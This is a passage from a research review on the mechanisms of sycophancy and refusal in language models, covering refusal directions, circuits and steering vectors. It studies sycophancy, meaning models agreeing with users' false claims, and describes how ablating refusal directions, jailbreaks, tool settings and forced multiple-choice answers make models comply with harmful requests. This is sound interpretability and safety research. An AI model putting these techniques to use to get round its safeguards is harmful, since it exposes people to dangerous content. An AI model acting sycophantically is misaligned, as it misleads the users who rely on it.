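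When a prompt has many possible answers, Shapira and colleagues pair each agreeing answer with each correction and average the log-odds that the agreeing answer is preferred. If the judgements fit the Bradley–Terry model, agreement gets the higher mean reward exactly when this average is positive. Agreement can therefore win most comparisons and still get the lower reward. For example, if agreeing answers were preferred 55% of the time in nine kinds of pair but only 5% of the time in a tenth, the average would be about −0.11, and correction would get the higher mean reward. If the judgements don't fit the model, the average has to exceed a margin that grows with the model's error.

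Judges may favour agreement because it seems more supportive, even if they don't share the user's belief. They may also share the user's mistake and prefer the answer they think is right. Because of this second possibility, Shapira and colleagues conjecture that feedback makes models more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, but they have not tested this.

They measured the reward gap directly. For each question with a user's mistake added, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. Agreement had the higher mean score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. They next drew several responses from a fine-tuned model and kept the one with the highest reward, which is another way of optimising for a reward. As they drew more responses, sycophancy increased on prompts where agreement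 had the higher mean score and decreased on the others. The theory therefore correctly predicts the direction of the change, but it doesn't imply that preference training makes a model more sycophantic overall, because correction scored higher on most of these prompts.

The remedy that Shapira and colleagues propose is to subtract a penalty λ from the reward of any response that agrees with a false claim. The smallest sufficient penalty is

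λ = max{0, (1/β) · log(m₁/m₀)},

where m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over agreeing responses and m₀ the average over corrections. In the worked example λ is 0.5, which cancels the gap and leaves agreement at 30%. Of all the models that are no more sycophantic than the starting one, this gives the one closest to ordinary RLHF. It requires a reliable way to detect agreement during training, and Shapira and colleagues have not tried it out, though they cite an earlier experiment in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. The penalty also only prevents an increase. If the model is already sycophantic when preference training starts, it stays that way.

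### Refusal in base models

Refusal is often not rare in recent base models, contrary to what the illustration assumed. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (Peng, Deng et al., 2026) measures how often three base models refuse direct harmful requests, and *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang et al., 2026) does the same for three others. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li et al., 2025) gives another figure for Llama-3.1-8B.

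| Base model | Harmful requests refused | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97.5% | Peng and colleagues |
| Llama-3-8B | 48.0% | Yu and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.5% | Peng and colleagues |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 35.2% | Yu and colleagues |
| Ministral-3-8B | 29.5% | Peng and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21% | Du and colleagues |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 15.6% | Yu and colleagues |

The rates depend on the requests and on what counts as refusing, as the two figures for Llama-3.1-8B show. Du and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal only if it opened with a phrase such as "I can't". But differences in method alone can't explain the spread between models, since Peng and colleagues' own figures range from 29.5% to 97.5%. A likely reason is that newer pretraining text contains more conversations in which an assistant refuses. Post-training can add very little to how often a model like Qwen3.5-9B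 refuses plain harmful requests.

Pretraining can make a model safer if developers design it to. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) describes models whose pretraining included regular reflections on safety. Before any fine-tuning, 9.89% of attacks succeeded against an ordinary base model, compared with 2.92% against a model with the reflections and 1.01% against a variant of that model. Developers therefore partly decide what pretraining supplies and what post-training adds.

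### The refusal direction before and after post-training

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" also looks for the refusal direction in base models. It takes the direction from each of four chat models and measures how closely activations at the end of harmful and harmless instructions align with it, in both the chat model and its base version. In the base models too, alignment was high for harmful instructions and low for harmless ones. The paper concludes that post-training uses an existing representation rather than building a new one.

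Du and colleagues used a different comparison and got a less clear-cut result. They found a separate refusal direction for each of three models: the Llama-3.1-8B base model, the Tülu 3 SFT checkpoint (the base model with only supervised fine-tuning), and Meta's chat model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The base model's direction had a very low cosine similarity with the other two. They then tested each direction in the other models, ablating it to stop refusals of harmful requests and adding it to cause refusals of harmless ones.

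| Model | Direction taken from | Harmful requests refused after ablation | Harmless requests refused after addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | No intervention | 21% | 1% |
| Base | Base | 17% | 59% |
| SFT | No intervention | 99% | 1% |
| SFT | SFT | 79% | 100% |
| SFT | Base | 99% | 85% |
| Instruct | No intervention | 98% | 0% |
| Instruct | Instruct | 1% | 100% |
| Instruct | SFT | 36% | 98% |
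| Instruct | Base | 95% | 8% |

The base model's refusal direction has almost no effect on the Instruct model. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction and that the base model's version generally doesn't transfer. The SFT model is a partial exception, because adding the base direction made it refuse 85% of harmless requests. Ablating the base direction had no effect on the SFT model, but even ablating that model's own direction only reduced refusals from 99% to 79%. Different developers trained the SFT and Instruct models from the same base model, so the difference between them doesn't show what preference training added.

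These findings are compatible with the earlier ones. Suppose harmful instructions differ from harmless ones by (1, 5) in a two-dimensional base model, and the chat model's refusal direction is (1, 0). Harmful instructions still score higher along the refusal direction, by 1, but the cosine between the two directions is only about 0.2. The base model would contain the distinction the chat model uses, alongside other, larger differences between the two sets of instructions. That distinction may also be closer to recognising harm than to refusing, since a base model can represent a request as harmful and still continue the text.

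Post-training changes some representations less than this. Du and colleagues also found a direction for whether a statement is true, and it was very similar in all three models. A probe from the base model classified true and false statements in the Instruct model about as well as the Instruct model's own probe, with accuracies within 4 percentage points on all six test sets. Steering with the base model's truth direction also worked about equally well. These results suggest that post-training leaves a model's representation of the truth largely intact, so a chat model that sycophantically agrees with a false claim has probably not lost the ability to tell true from false.

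### How small a change refusal needs

Yu and colleagues searched base models for a refusal circuit, a small set of feed-forward neurons that is enough by itself to make the model refuse harmful requests and without which the model complies. In each of the three models they studied, they found one containing less than 1% of the feed-forward neurons. On a dataset they had not used in the search, the model refused every harmful request when all the other feed-forward neurons were switched off, and none when only the circuit was switched off. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, switching off the circuit raised the rate of harmful compliance from 33–48% to 88–91%, far more than switching off the same number of random neurons.

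The 100% result for isolated circuits is weaker evidence than it appears, because the search rewards a circuit for refusing but never for answering a harmless request. A circuit that refused everything would therefore pass. The removal test is stronger evidence because it shows that the base model's own refusals depend on these neurons.

Yu and colleagues then fine-tuned the Llama base model on safety data and followed the circuit from one checkpoint to the next, starting each search from the previous circuit. The overlap between neighbouring circuits fell from 98% to 78% over 20 checkpoints. This decline may not reflect gradual change in the model, because independent searches on a single checkpoint found circuits that overlapped by only 26% on average. A model evidently has many small sets of neurons that can produce refusals. Low overlap between two circuits is therefore weak evidence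 that their mechanisms differ, whether the comparison is between checkpoints or between refusal and sycophancy.

Yu and colleagues allowed safety training to change only the neurons in the base model's refusal circuit. Averaged over three models and two sets of attacks, harmful compliance was 2.29 percentage points lower than after ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and with DPO it was 6.47 points lower. The models also refused fewer harmless requests and kept nearly all their general ability. Ordinary training changes many more weights, but this evidently isn't necessary. The result supports the view that refusal is shallow, in that it requires few components and post-training adds little to it.

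### Sycophancy stage by stage

*Don't Blame The Preferences*, by Yang and colleagues, reports the closest equivalent for sycophancy. The paper tested every released checkpoint of SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers have published most of the training data. Tülu 3 starts from Llama-3.1-8B. SycEval measured giving in to pushback, ELEPHANT measured social sycophancy, and a set of political, philosophical and technical questions measured opinion matching. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic responses. In the opinion test, 50% is neutral.

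| Kind of sycophancy | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving in to pushback | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinion matching | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
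| Social sycophancy | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine rows, by 4.2 percentage points on average. In every row, the SFT checkpoint already scored at least 92% as high as the model did after preference training. The largest late increase, for opinion matching in OLMo 3, came after preference training, during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is not the main cause of sycophancy in these models.

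Post-training affects each kind of sycophancy differently. Social sycophancy jumps during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), opinion matching rises more gradually from a base rate that is already above neutral, and giving in to pushback becomes less common than in the base model. SmolLM3 complicates the last pattern. It has an extra stage between pretraining and SFT, after which it gave in only 24.5% of the time, and SFT then more than doubled that rate.

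The pushback scores also combine two subjects that moved in opposite directions. SFT reduced the rate at which Tülu 3 abandoned correct answers from 54.6% to 27.6% on school mathematics, but raised it from 61.2% to 79.6% on medical questions. SmolLM3's rates changed in the same directions between its base and SFT checkpoints. The fall in mathematics may reflect greater ability more than greater independence, because a model that has become better at arithmetic can check a user's correction, whereas medical claims are harder to check.

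The models also became better at telling good corrections from bad ones. The Tülu 3 base model switched from a wrong answer to the right one in 64.6% of cases and from right to wrong in 59.0%, so it accepted false corrections nearly as often as true ones. After preference training, the figures were 78.5% and 45.1%. In OLMo 3, however, the gap between the two rates shrank after SFT.

Preference training also seems to affect some forms of social sycophancy more than the average scores suggest. ELEPHANT includes posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On these posts, preference training raised the share of OLMo 3's replies that emotionally validated the writer from 74.0% to 87.6%, and the share that avoided direct guidance from 65.8% to 83.9%. In Tülu 3, avoidance of direct guidance rose from 67.2% to 82.8%. Yang and colleagues leave avoidance of direct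 guidance out of the average in the table above.

### The trouble with scoring base models

Sycophancy is difficult to measure in base models because they often ramble, repeat themselves or invent further questions. Yang and colleagues gave them plain question-and-answer prompts and, for social sycophancy, scored only coherent replies that addressed the user's situation, which left between 15% and 48% of the replies. For SmolLM3's base model, this filtering raised the measured rate of emotional validation in replies to requests for advice from 22.0% to 36.9%. The remaining replies may come from the requests that most resemble ordinary advice columns, and nobody knows how the model would have answered the others coherently.

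In one task, the models had to give a single label for whether the writer of a post was at fault. The base models' scores on this task are meaningless because each model gave almost the same label every time. The OLMo 3 base model sided with the writer in 99.7% of the posts where the forum had not, and the SmolLM3 base model did so in 0.2%. The large rise in social sycophancy during SFT is probably real, because it far exceeds the effect of the filter, but its exact size is uncertain.

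The high base rates for pushback also seem to contradict Yao and colleagues, who found that base models rarely drop a stated answer when the user objects. A difference between the tests may explain this. Every objection in Yang and colleagues' test names the wrong answer that the user wants, and half of them come before the question, when the model has not yet answered. A base model can then fail by repeating what is in the prompt, which Yao and colleagues also found that every base model tends to do. Post-training seems to add the tendency to back down in conversation after having answered.

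### Whether preferences are to blame

Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They found a direction for opinion matching in each final model and measured how strongly each training example activated it. On average, SFT and preference examples scored about the same in SmolLM3, SFT examples scored slightly higher in Tülu 3, and preference examples scored higher in OLMo 3. But the models were trained on between 7 and 43 times as many SFT examples as preference examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets in each family were all SFT datasets.

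This evidence is weaker than the benchmark results. For OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, the top dataset consists of maths problems about named people, such as a farmer, Mr. Johnson, weighing his cows. Solving such a problem is not sycophantic, so the direction probably responds in part to a personal or cheerful style. Counting examples also gives equal weight to an answer to imitate and a pair of answers to compare, although they train the model in different ways.

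Two further findings mean that preferences could still be a cause. In all three families, the preferred answers in the preference data scored higher on the sycophancy direction than the rejected ones, as Shapira and colleagues' account predicts. Some of the SFT answers also came from other companies' models, which had already been through preference training. Human judges' preference for agreement could therefore reach a new model through its SFT data, and a comparison of that model's own checkpoints would make SFT look like the cause.

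The withdrawal of a ChatGPT update is also good evidence that preference signals can make a chat model more sycophantic. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because the update had made it noticeably more sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues cite OpenAI's explanation that post-training had given too much weight to short-term preference signals. Such signals can include users' ratings of replies to their own messages. This is a company's account of its own mistake, not a controlled experiment. The update also changed a model that had already been through post-training, so the case doesn't show where the model's sycophancy first came from.

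### Both behaviours in the same checkpoints

Yang and colleagues' sycophancy tests included the SFT model from Du and colleagues' study of refusal, and both teams compared it with the same base model, so their results can go side by side. The last column gives the change in log-odds because percentages are misleading here: refusal has much more room to rise than opinion matching. In the worked examples, reward training shifts the log-odds by β times the reward gap. SFT doesn't follow that rule, but log-odds still allow a fairer comparison.

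| Behaviour | Llama-3.1-8B base | Tülu 3 after SFT | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | 21% | 99% | +5.9 |
| Social sycophancy | 47.5% | 74.5% | +1.2 |
| Giving in to pushback, medicine | 61.2% | 79.6% | +0.9 |
| Opinion matching | 72.1% | 84.8% | +0.8 |
| Giving in to pushback, mathematics | 54.6% | 27.6% | −1.1 |

The figure for refusal is rough, since it comes from only 100 requests and one more compliance would change it a lot. Still, SFT clearly changed refusal far more than it changed any kind of sycophancy. The model went from refusing occasionally to refusing almost always, while most kinds of sycophancy were already common in the base model and became somewhat more so.

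Version (a) fits the first four rows, because one stage of training raised all four behaviours. The fall in mathematics fits only if greater ability explains it. Version (b), which puts refusal and sycophancy at opposite ends of one axis, fits only the mathematics row. SFT made the model both refuse more and validate users more, which is hard to reconcile with a single axis of accommodation, at least one that covers social sycophancy.

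The match with version (a) is weak evidence, though, because supervised fine-tuning also teaches a model to answer questions and write in an assistant's voice, and either of these could affect how it responds to users, as could learning to refuse. Isolating the effect of the refusal examples would require two training runs from the same base model, identical except that one leaves those examples out. If sycophancy rose equally in both runs, the refusal examples would not be its source, and the two behaviours would share their timing only because of how developers organise training.

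## Steering experiments on refusal

Steering and ablation directly test what controls refusal inside the finished model. Comparing checkpoints can't show this, though it can show when refusal becomes common. Most steering and ablation work builds on the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found in 13 open chat models.

### Finding the refusal direction

The models came from five families and ranged from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Arditi and colleagues ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model. They recorded the residual stream at the template tokens, the fixed markers between the user's instruction and the model's reply. These markers are identical in every prompt, so any difference in the activations there comes from the text before them.

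They calculated a difference in means at every layer for each of these tokens, which gives 160 candidate directions for a model with 32 layers and five template tokens. They then tested each candidate on another 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions. The best candidate had to stop refusals when they ablated it and cause refusals when they added it, while otherwise changing the model's output very little. The chosen direction is therefore the candidate that controlled refusal most effectively, which may not be the one with the largest difference between the two sets of instructions.

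The main tests used new prompts. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. When Arditi and colleagues ablated the direction at every layer and token, refusals fell steeply and the models produced harmful content. In a later experiment by Du and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, refusals fell from 98% to 1%. Adding the direction at a single layer made the models refuse harmless instructions they would normally follow. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous.

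Refusal rates depend on how researchers identify a refusal. Arditi and colleagues searched for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and separately used a classifier to judge whether each reply was harmful. Yang and colleagues, who studied steering in a reasoning model, compared both methods with human labels for 50 replies. Phrase matching caught 36% of the refusals, and a classifier caught 84%.

Removing the direction left most other abilities intact. Llama-3 70B's score fell from 79.9% to 79.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 91.2% to 90.8% on school mathematics. The largest model in each family lost more on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, with drops of 1.0 to 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues point out that TruthfulQA's questions on misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss.

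### What "necessary and sufficient" means

Arditi and colleagues call the direction necessary for refusal, meaning that the model stops refusing harmful requests when they ablate it, and sufficient, meaning that the model refuses harmless requests when they add it. Both claims are about changing one thing in an otherwise intact model, and neither rules out other directions with the same effects.

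For example, suppose a model refuses whenever two coordinates sum to more than 5. A harmful request produces (4, 4) and a harmless one (0, 0). Removing either coordinate from the harmful request leaves a sum of 4, so the model complies. Adding 6 to either coordinate of the harmless request makes the model refuse it. The two perpendicular directions are therefore each necessary and sufficient for refusal in this sense, and so is every direction between them.

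The tests also don't establish what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues use "refusal direction" to describe its effect, and accept that it may represent something like harm or danger, or something with no simple name. They present the work as an existence proof, not as a study of the best way to find such directions.

Some evidence suggests that models use the refusal direction without steering. Arditi and colleagues took a nonsense string known to stop Qwen 1.8B from refusing and added it to harmful instructions. The model's activations then aligned with the refusal direction about as weakly as they did for harmless instructions. Random strings of the same length had no such effect. This test covered only one string and one small model.

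### Cones and independent directions

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent, instead of averaging activations, to search for other directions that control refusal but have little effect on the answers to harmless prompts. Ablating the usual difference-in-means direction lowered Gemma 2 9B's TruthfulQA score from 61.1 to 52.8, while ablating a direction found by gradient descent lowered it only to 56.7. The difference in means therefore probably contains more than refusal.

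They then searched for groups of perpendicular directions b₁, …, b_N such that every mixture

r = λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with no λ below zero,

also controls refusal. Such a set of mixtures is called a cone. In the example with two coordinates, the cone is the quarter of the plane where neither coordinate is negative. Wollschläger and colleagues sampled 256 directions from each cone and found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3 families. As they added dimensions, more of the sampled directions had only a weak effect. Larger Qwen2.5 models supported larger cones, possibly because they have a wider residual stream, with 5,120 entries in the 14B model and 1,536 in the 1.5B model.

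Finding a cone doesn't prove that there are several mechanisms, since the example has a two-dimensional cone even though its decision depends on a single sum. Perpendicular directions can also affect each other. When Wollschläger and colleagues ablated one of two such refusal directions, the other became weaker in later layers.

They therefore defined a stricter condition, representational independence: two directions are independent if ablating either one leaves the cosine between the activations and the other unchanged at every layer. Several directions came close to meeting this condition, and each still reduced refusals far more than a random direction did. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of these directions together weakened refusal further, though each direction after the fourth added less. Ablating several difference-in-means directions from different layers brought no such improvement.

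These results are good evidence that several separate signals contribute to refusal. The signals could still feed into a common final step, as the two coordinates do in the example. Wollschläger and colleagues mention that they trained all the directions on the same target answers, which may have made it harder to find distinct mechanisms.

### Different reasons for refusing

Models also decline requests for reasons other than harm, such as when a request is incomplete, exceeds the model's abilities or treats the model as a person with a body. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, found a direction for each of 11 categories of refusal, including these and hate speech, help with crime and professional advice. In Gemma-2-9B, most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, and some were almost perpendicular. Directions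 for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to those for incomplete or impossible requests.

Steering along any of the 11 directions nevertheless had much the same effect on how often the model refused. With the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, Gemma refused all the requests it should refuse, but also 97% of the harmless ones. Effective directions are hard to tell apart at that strength, because the model refuses nearly everything. But Joad and colleagues also tried weaker steering and found broadly the same trade-off between correct and wrongful refusals across directions.

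The wording of the replies differed more. The direction for requests that treat the model as a person produced replies stressing that the model is not human. The direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, and some of the safety directions produced warnings about harm or illegality.

Ablation separated the categories more clearly. Joad and colleagues ablated each of the 11 directions and measured what share of the model's usual refusals disappeared. The median was 6.5% in Qwen-7B, 19.5% in Llama-3-8B and 1.3% in Gemma-2-9B. Ablating a direction calculated from a mixture of all the categories removed 87.1%, 69.5% and 81.1%. In another test, ablating a direction from safety refusals alone removed most safety refusals, but the models still declined about 30% to 50% of the incomplete, impossible or personal requests. A direction from one category therefore doesn't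 capture everything that maintains refusals in the others.

Features found with sparse autoencoders may explain how the directions can differ and still have similar effects. Joad and colleagues looked for features that were active more often when a model refused than when it complied. They found a small core of features that many categories shared and a larger set specific to a few categories. Each direction combines the core with some of the specific features, so steering along any direction activates the core.

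Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, made a more tightly controlled comparison using 213 sets of four similar prompts. In a set, one prompt might ask for a fictional person's phone number, which the model cannot know, and another for a real person's, which it should not reveal. The other two prompts were close variants that the model could answer. Subtracting the model's activations on each variant from those on its counterpart gave one direction for refusals due to ignorance and another for refusals due to safety.

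In six models, the cosine between these directions peaked at 0.70 to 0.79. This is higher than most of the values Joad and colleagues report, partly because the matched prompts remove differences of topic, and partly because Son and colleagues report the value at the layer where the two directions are closest. A probe trained on safety refusals also identified 80% to 86% of the knowledge cases correctly, but a probe trained on the knowledge cases identified only 58% to 63% of the safety cases correctly, where chance is 50%.

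The two kinds of refusal differed most clearly in the later layers. Son and colleagues conclude that the model first commits to refusing and then specifies the reason. If so, much of the refusal direction represents declining to answer in general, and comparing it with sycophancy would not necessarily show how sycophancy relates to the model's response to harm.

### Recognising harm and refusing

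Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tried to separate recognising harm from refusing. The two usually occur together, so the team studied harmful instructions that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the instruction, the activations for accepted harmful instructions resembled those for other harmful instructions. At the last template token, just before the reply, they resembled those for accepted harmless instructions. Refused harmless instructions showed the reverse pattern. Activations at the earlier token therefore mainly reflected whether the instruction was harmful, and those at the later token whether the model would refuse.

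This gave two directions, one for harmfulness and one for refusal, with a cosine of only about 0.1 in Llama-2. Adding either one made models refuse harmless instructions. To distinguish their effects, Zhao and colleagues told the model that a user wanted to make a cake, asked whether this could cause harm, and instructed it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. The model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction did not change it.

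Zhao and colleagues' test clearly shows that the directions have different effects. It is weaker evidence for their conclusion that the refusal direction produces refusals without changing the model's judgement of harm. "No" is also a natural way to begin a refusal, so a push toward refusing might produce it regardless of that judgement. When they replaced the cake with a bomb, adding the refusal direction changed a correct "Certainly" to "No".

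A later attempt to replicate the result only partly succeeded. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found that adding a harm direction reversed 33% of the answers in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an initial effect of 23% fell to zero in a stricter test that controlled for steering strength and compared against random directions.

Evidence from outside this task also supports the separation. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusal) suppressed the refusal signal while the harm signal stayed high. The harm signal also remained largely intact after fine-tuning that taught models to accept harmful instructions. In Qwen2, a detector based on the harm signal correctly classified 75% of jailbreaks that relied on persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to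 identify unsafe content.

A model can therefore still recognize harm after steering or fine-tuning has disabled its refusals. This supports the view that refusal is shallow, because it suggests that refusal is a thin control acting on knowledge the model has independently.

The separation also provides the independent measure of harm recognition needed to test version (b). If a model complies with a harmful request in order to please the user, the refusal signal should be low and the harm signal high. If it complies because it did not recognize the harm, both should be low.

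### How separate the two are

Part of the difference between the harmfulness and refusal directions comes from where researchers measure them. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) calculated both directions just before the reply. They found them closely aligned in the models where they could estimate both, with cosines at 76% to 97% of the highest value the data allowed. The low cosine in Llama-2 is between directions measured at different tokens, so it is not evidence that the two signals are separate everywhere in the model.

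The separation also varies between models. Reblitz-Richardson ablated the refusal direction and tested whether the model could still judge if actions were right or wrong. Accuracy hardly changed in OLMo-3-7B, going from 75% to 73%. In Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 75% to 60.4%, while ablating random directions left it at about 74.7%. Ablating the refusal direction in Llama therefore also damages something that moral judgement needs, and general tests such as MMLU would not detect this.

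A second experiment suggests why. Reblitz-Richardson took pairs of matched requests that should receive opposite moral judgements and copied activations from one request to the other. Some copies were limited to the moral subspace, a small set of directions that distinguish moral from neutral text. In OLMo-3, a copy limited to 16 directions reproduced 66% of the full copy's effect on moral judgement but only 24% of its effect on refusal. Most of what affected refusal in that model lay outside the moral subspace, and the part inside it mainly signalled harm. In Llama-3.1-8B, the limited copy reproduced 79% of the effect on judgement and 85% of that on refusal.

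Refusal in OLMo-3 seems to depend on a fairly narrow signal of harm, while in Llama-3.1 it draws on moral content more broadly. The OLMo-3 result comes from only 42 pairs, and the confidence interval for a related measure of the gap between judgement and refusal includes zero. If the result holds, a shallow mechanism could control refusal in both models but draw on much more of the model's knowledge in Llama-3.1 than in OLMo-3.

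### When harm does not trigger refusal

A model may also detect harm and comply without any change to its weights or activations. Rodríguez and colleagues gave eight models the same harmful requests in ordinary conversation and in a setting where they could call external tools. Every model refused less often when it had tools. The refusal rate fell from 94.1% to 9.6% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 93.5% to 78.0% in Gemma-4-12B. Making the relevant tools visible while instructing the model to reply in prose accounted for 35% to 88% of the drop.

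Rodríguez and colleagues found that the harm signal was still present in requests with tools. A harm direction from ordinary conversation scored a random harmful request above a random harmless one 76% to 91% of the time (AUROC 0.76 to 0.91), compared with 50% for guessing. At the same signal strength, however, the models were less likely to refuse with tools than in ordinary conversation, and the gap was largest where the signal was weakest. Tools therefore seem to raise how strong the harm signal must be to trigger a refusal.

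However, the model may represent harm somewhat differently in the two settings, since the harm directions for conversation and tools had a cosine similarity of only 0.22 to 0.71. The researchers also had to define compliance differently, as a call to one of the relevant tools in the tool setting and by a classifier's verdict on the reply in conversation, so the measured difference in refusal rates may not be exact.

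Answer format can have a similar effect. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova et al., 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. The model refused some of them when they were open-ended, but almost never when it had to choose from four lettered answers. For questions it usually refused in open form, the cosine between its activations and the refusal direction was 0.11 to 0.12. In the multiple-choice versions it was 0.035 to 0.038, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts.

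Epifantsev and colleagues then disabled ten attention heads (units that move information between tokens) that help the model select a letter. The probability of the correct letter fell from about 77% to 65%, and the probability of a word that typically begins a refusal rose from under 1% to about 5%. Disabling random heads from the same layers had little effect. Choosing a letter therefore seems to compete with refusing, although refusal only partly returned. The evidence from the other model, Qwen3-8B, was much weaker.

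*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) found that in languages with less training data, such as Hindi and Turkish, models often encode a request as harmful but do not activate the refusal direction strongly enough to refuse.

In all these cases, the refusal direction may still work as Arditi and colleagues describe, but the situation determines whether the model activates it. If praise or disappointment makes a model comply, the remark may have raised the threshold for refusing, as tools appear to do, without involving any mechanism specific to sycophancy. A neutral change of format would be a useful control in tests of refusal under pressure.

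### Models that reason before answering

Yang and colleagues found that a single direction gave less control over refusal in a distilled Llama model than it usually does in ordinary chat models, because the model's written reasoning also helped maintain the refusal. With the original reasoning in place, a direction taken from the end of the instruction overturned 39% of refusals, and one taken from the end of the reasoning overturned 43%.

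Written reasoning can also reverse GPT-OSS-20B's decision to refuse or comply. Reblitz-Richardson placed arguments at the start of the model's reasoning. Arguments for refusing made it refuse all 7 harmless requests in the test, and arguments for complying overturned 6 of 10 refusals of harmful requests. These samples are very small, but they suggest the decision is not fixed before the reasoning begins.

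### Few dimensions, but more than one

Refusal is unusually easy to control in ordinary chat models. A few directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are enough to turn it on or off with fairly little effect on other abilities. But several directions influence refusal separately, so it is not one-dimensional. Different kinds of refusal also involve additional components, and recognition of harm can persist when refusal fails.

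The same sycophancy direction could have a cosine near zero with a refusal direction derived from harmful requests and a higher cosine with one derived from requests the model cannot answer. A single cosine therefore cannot settle whether refusal and sycophancy share a mechanism. A better comparison would use several refusal directions and a separate harm direction, and test how changing each behaviour affects the other.

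## Steering experiments on sycophancy

Adding or ablating a single direction can turn refusal on or off in many chat models, but similar experiments on sycophancy have given weaker and less consistent results. Researchers can usually make a model more or less sycophantic by adding a vector, but the size of the effect depends on the model and the kind of sycophancy. Some vectors also make the model disagree with users who are right.

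### How researchers make a sycophancy vector

The usual method, contrastive activation addition (CAA), dates from a 2024 paper on Llama 2 by Nina Rimsky and colleagues. It uses pairs of prompts with the same question, one ending in a sycophantic answer and the other in an honest one. If h⁺ᵢ and h⁻ᵢ are the activations for pair i at some layer, the vector is

v = (1/N) Σᵢ (h⁺ᵢ − h⁻ᵢ).

The steering vector v is a difference in means in which the content of each question largely cancels out. Steering with a negative multiple of v should make the model less sycophantic.

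What v represents depends on how the two prompts in each pair differ. If the sycophantic answer is usually option A, for example, v will partly represent the letter A. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by reordering the options so that both prompts end with "Answer: (A)". In one prompt, option A is the user's mistake, and in the other it is the right answer. These answers still differ in both truth and deference to the user, so v could represent either or both.

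Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and others introduced in 2025, come from free-text responses instead of fixed answers. Given a description of a trait such as sycophancy, an automated pipeline generates responses that show the trait and responses that don't, then filters out unsuitable ones. It averages the activations over each response and subtracts the mean for responses without the trait from the mean for responses with it. Because the average covers the whole response, the vector may include tone as well as deference.

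Tone may affect CAA vectors too. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2025), in *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits*, compared a CAA vector for sycophancy with vectors for six personality traits and found it most similar to the extraversion vector. They did not test whether this similarity affects what the vector does.

### False agreement, genuine agreement and praise

Vennemeyer and colleagues made separate vectors for false agreement, genuine agreement and praise, using nine sets of simple questions on arithmetic, translation and other facts. In layers 2 to 10 of Qwen3-30B, the vectors for false and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine of about 0.99, so the activations there distinguish agreement from disagreement but not false agreement from genuine agreement. The cosine then fell to about 0.07 at layer 25 and partly recovered from layer 30. The praise vector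 had a cosine below 0.2 with the other two at every layer. Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed a similar pattern.

Steering with each vector mainly changed the matching behaviour. The table gives the average change across layers, in percentage points.

| Model | Vector | Change in the matching behaviour | Largest change in another behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | False agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
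| | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | False agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 |
| | Genuine agreement | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | False agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

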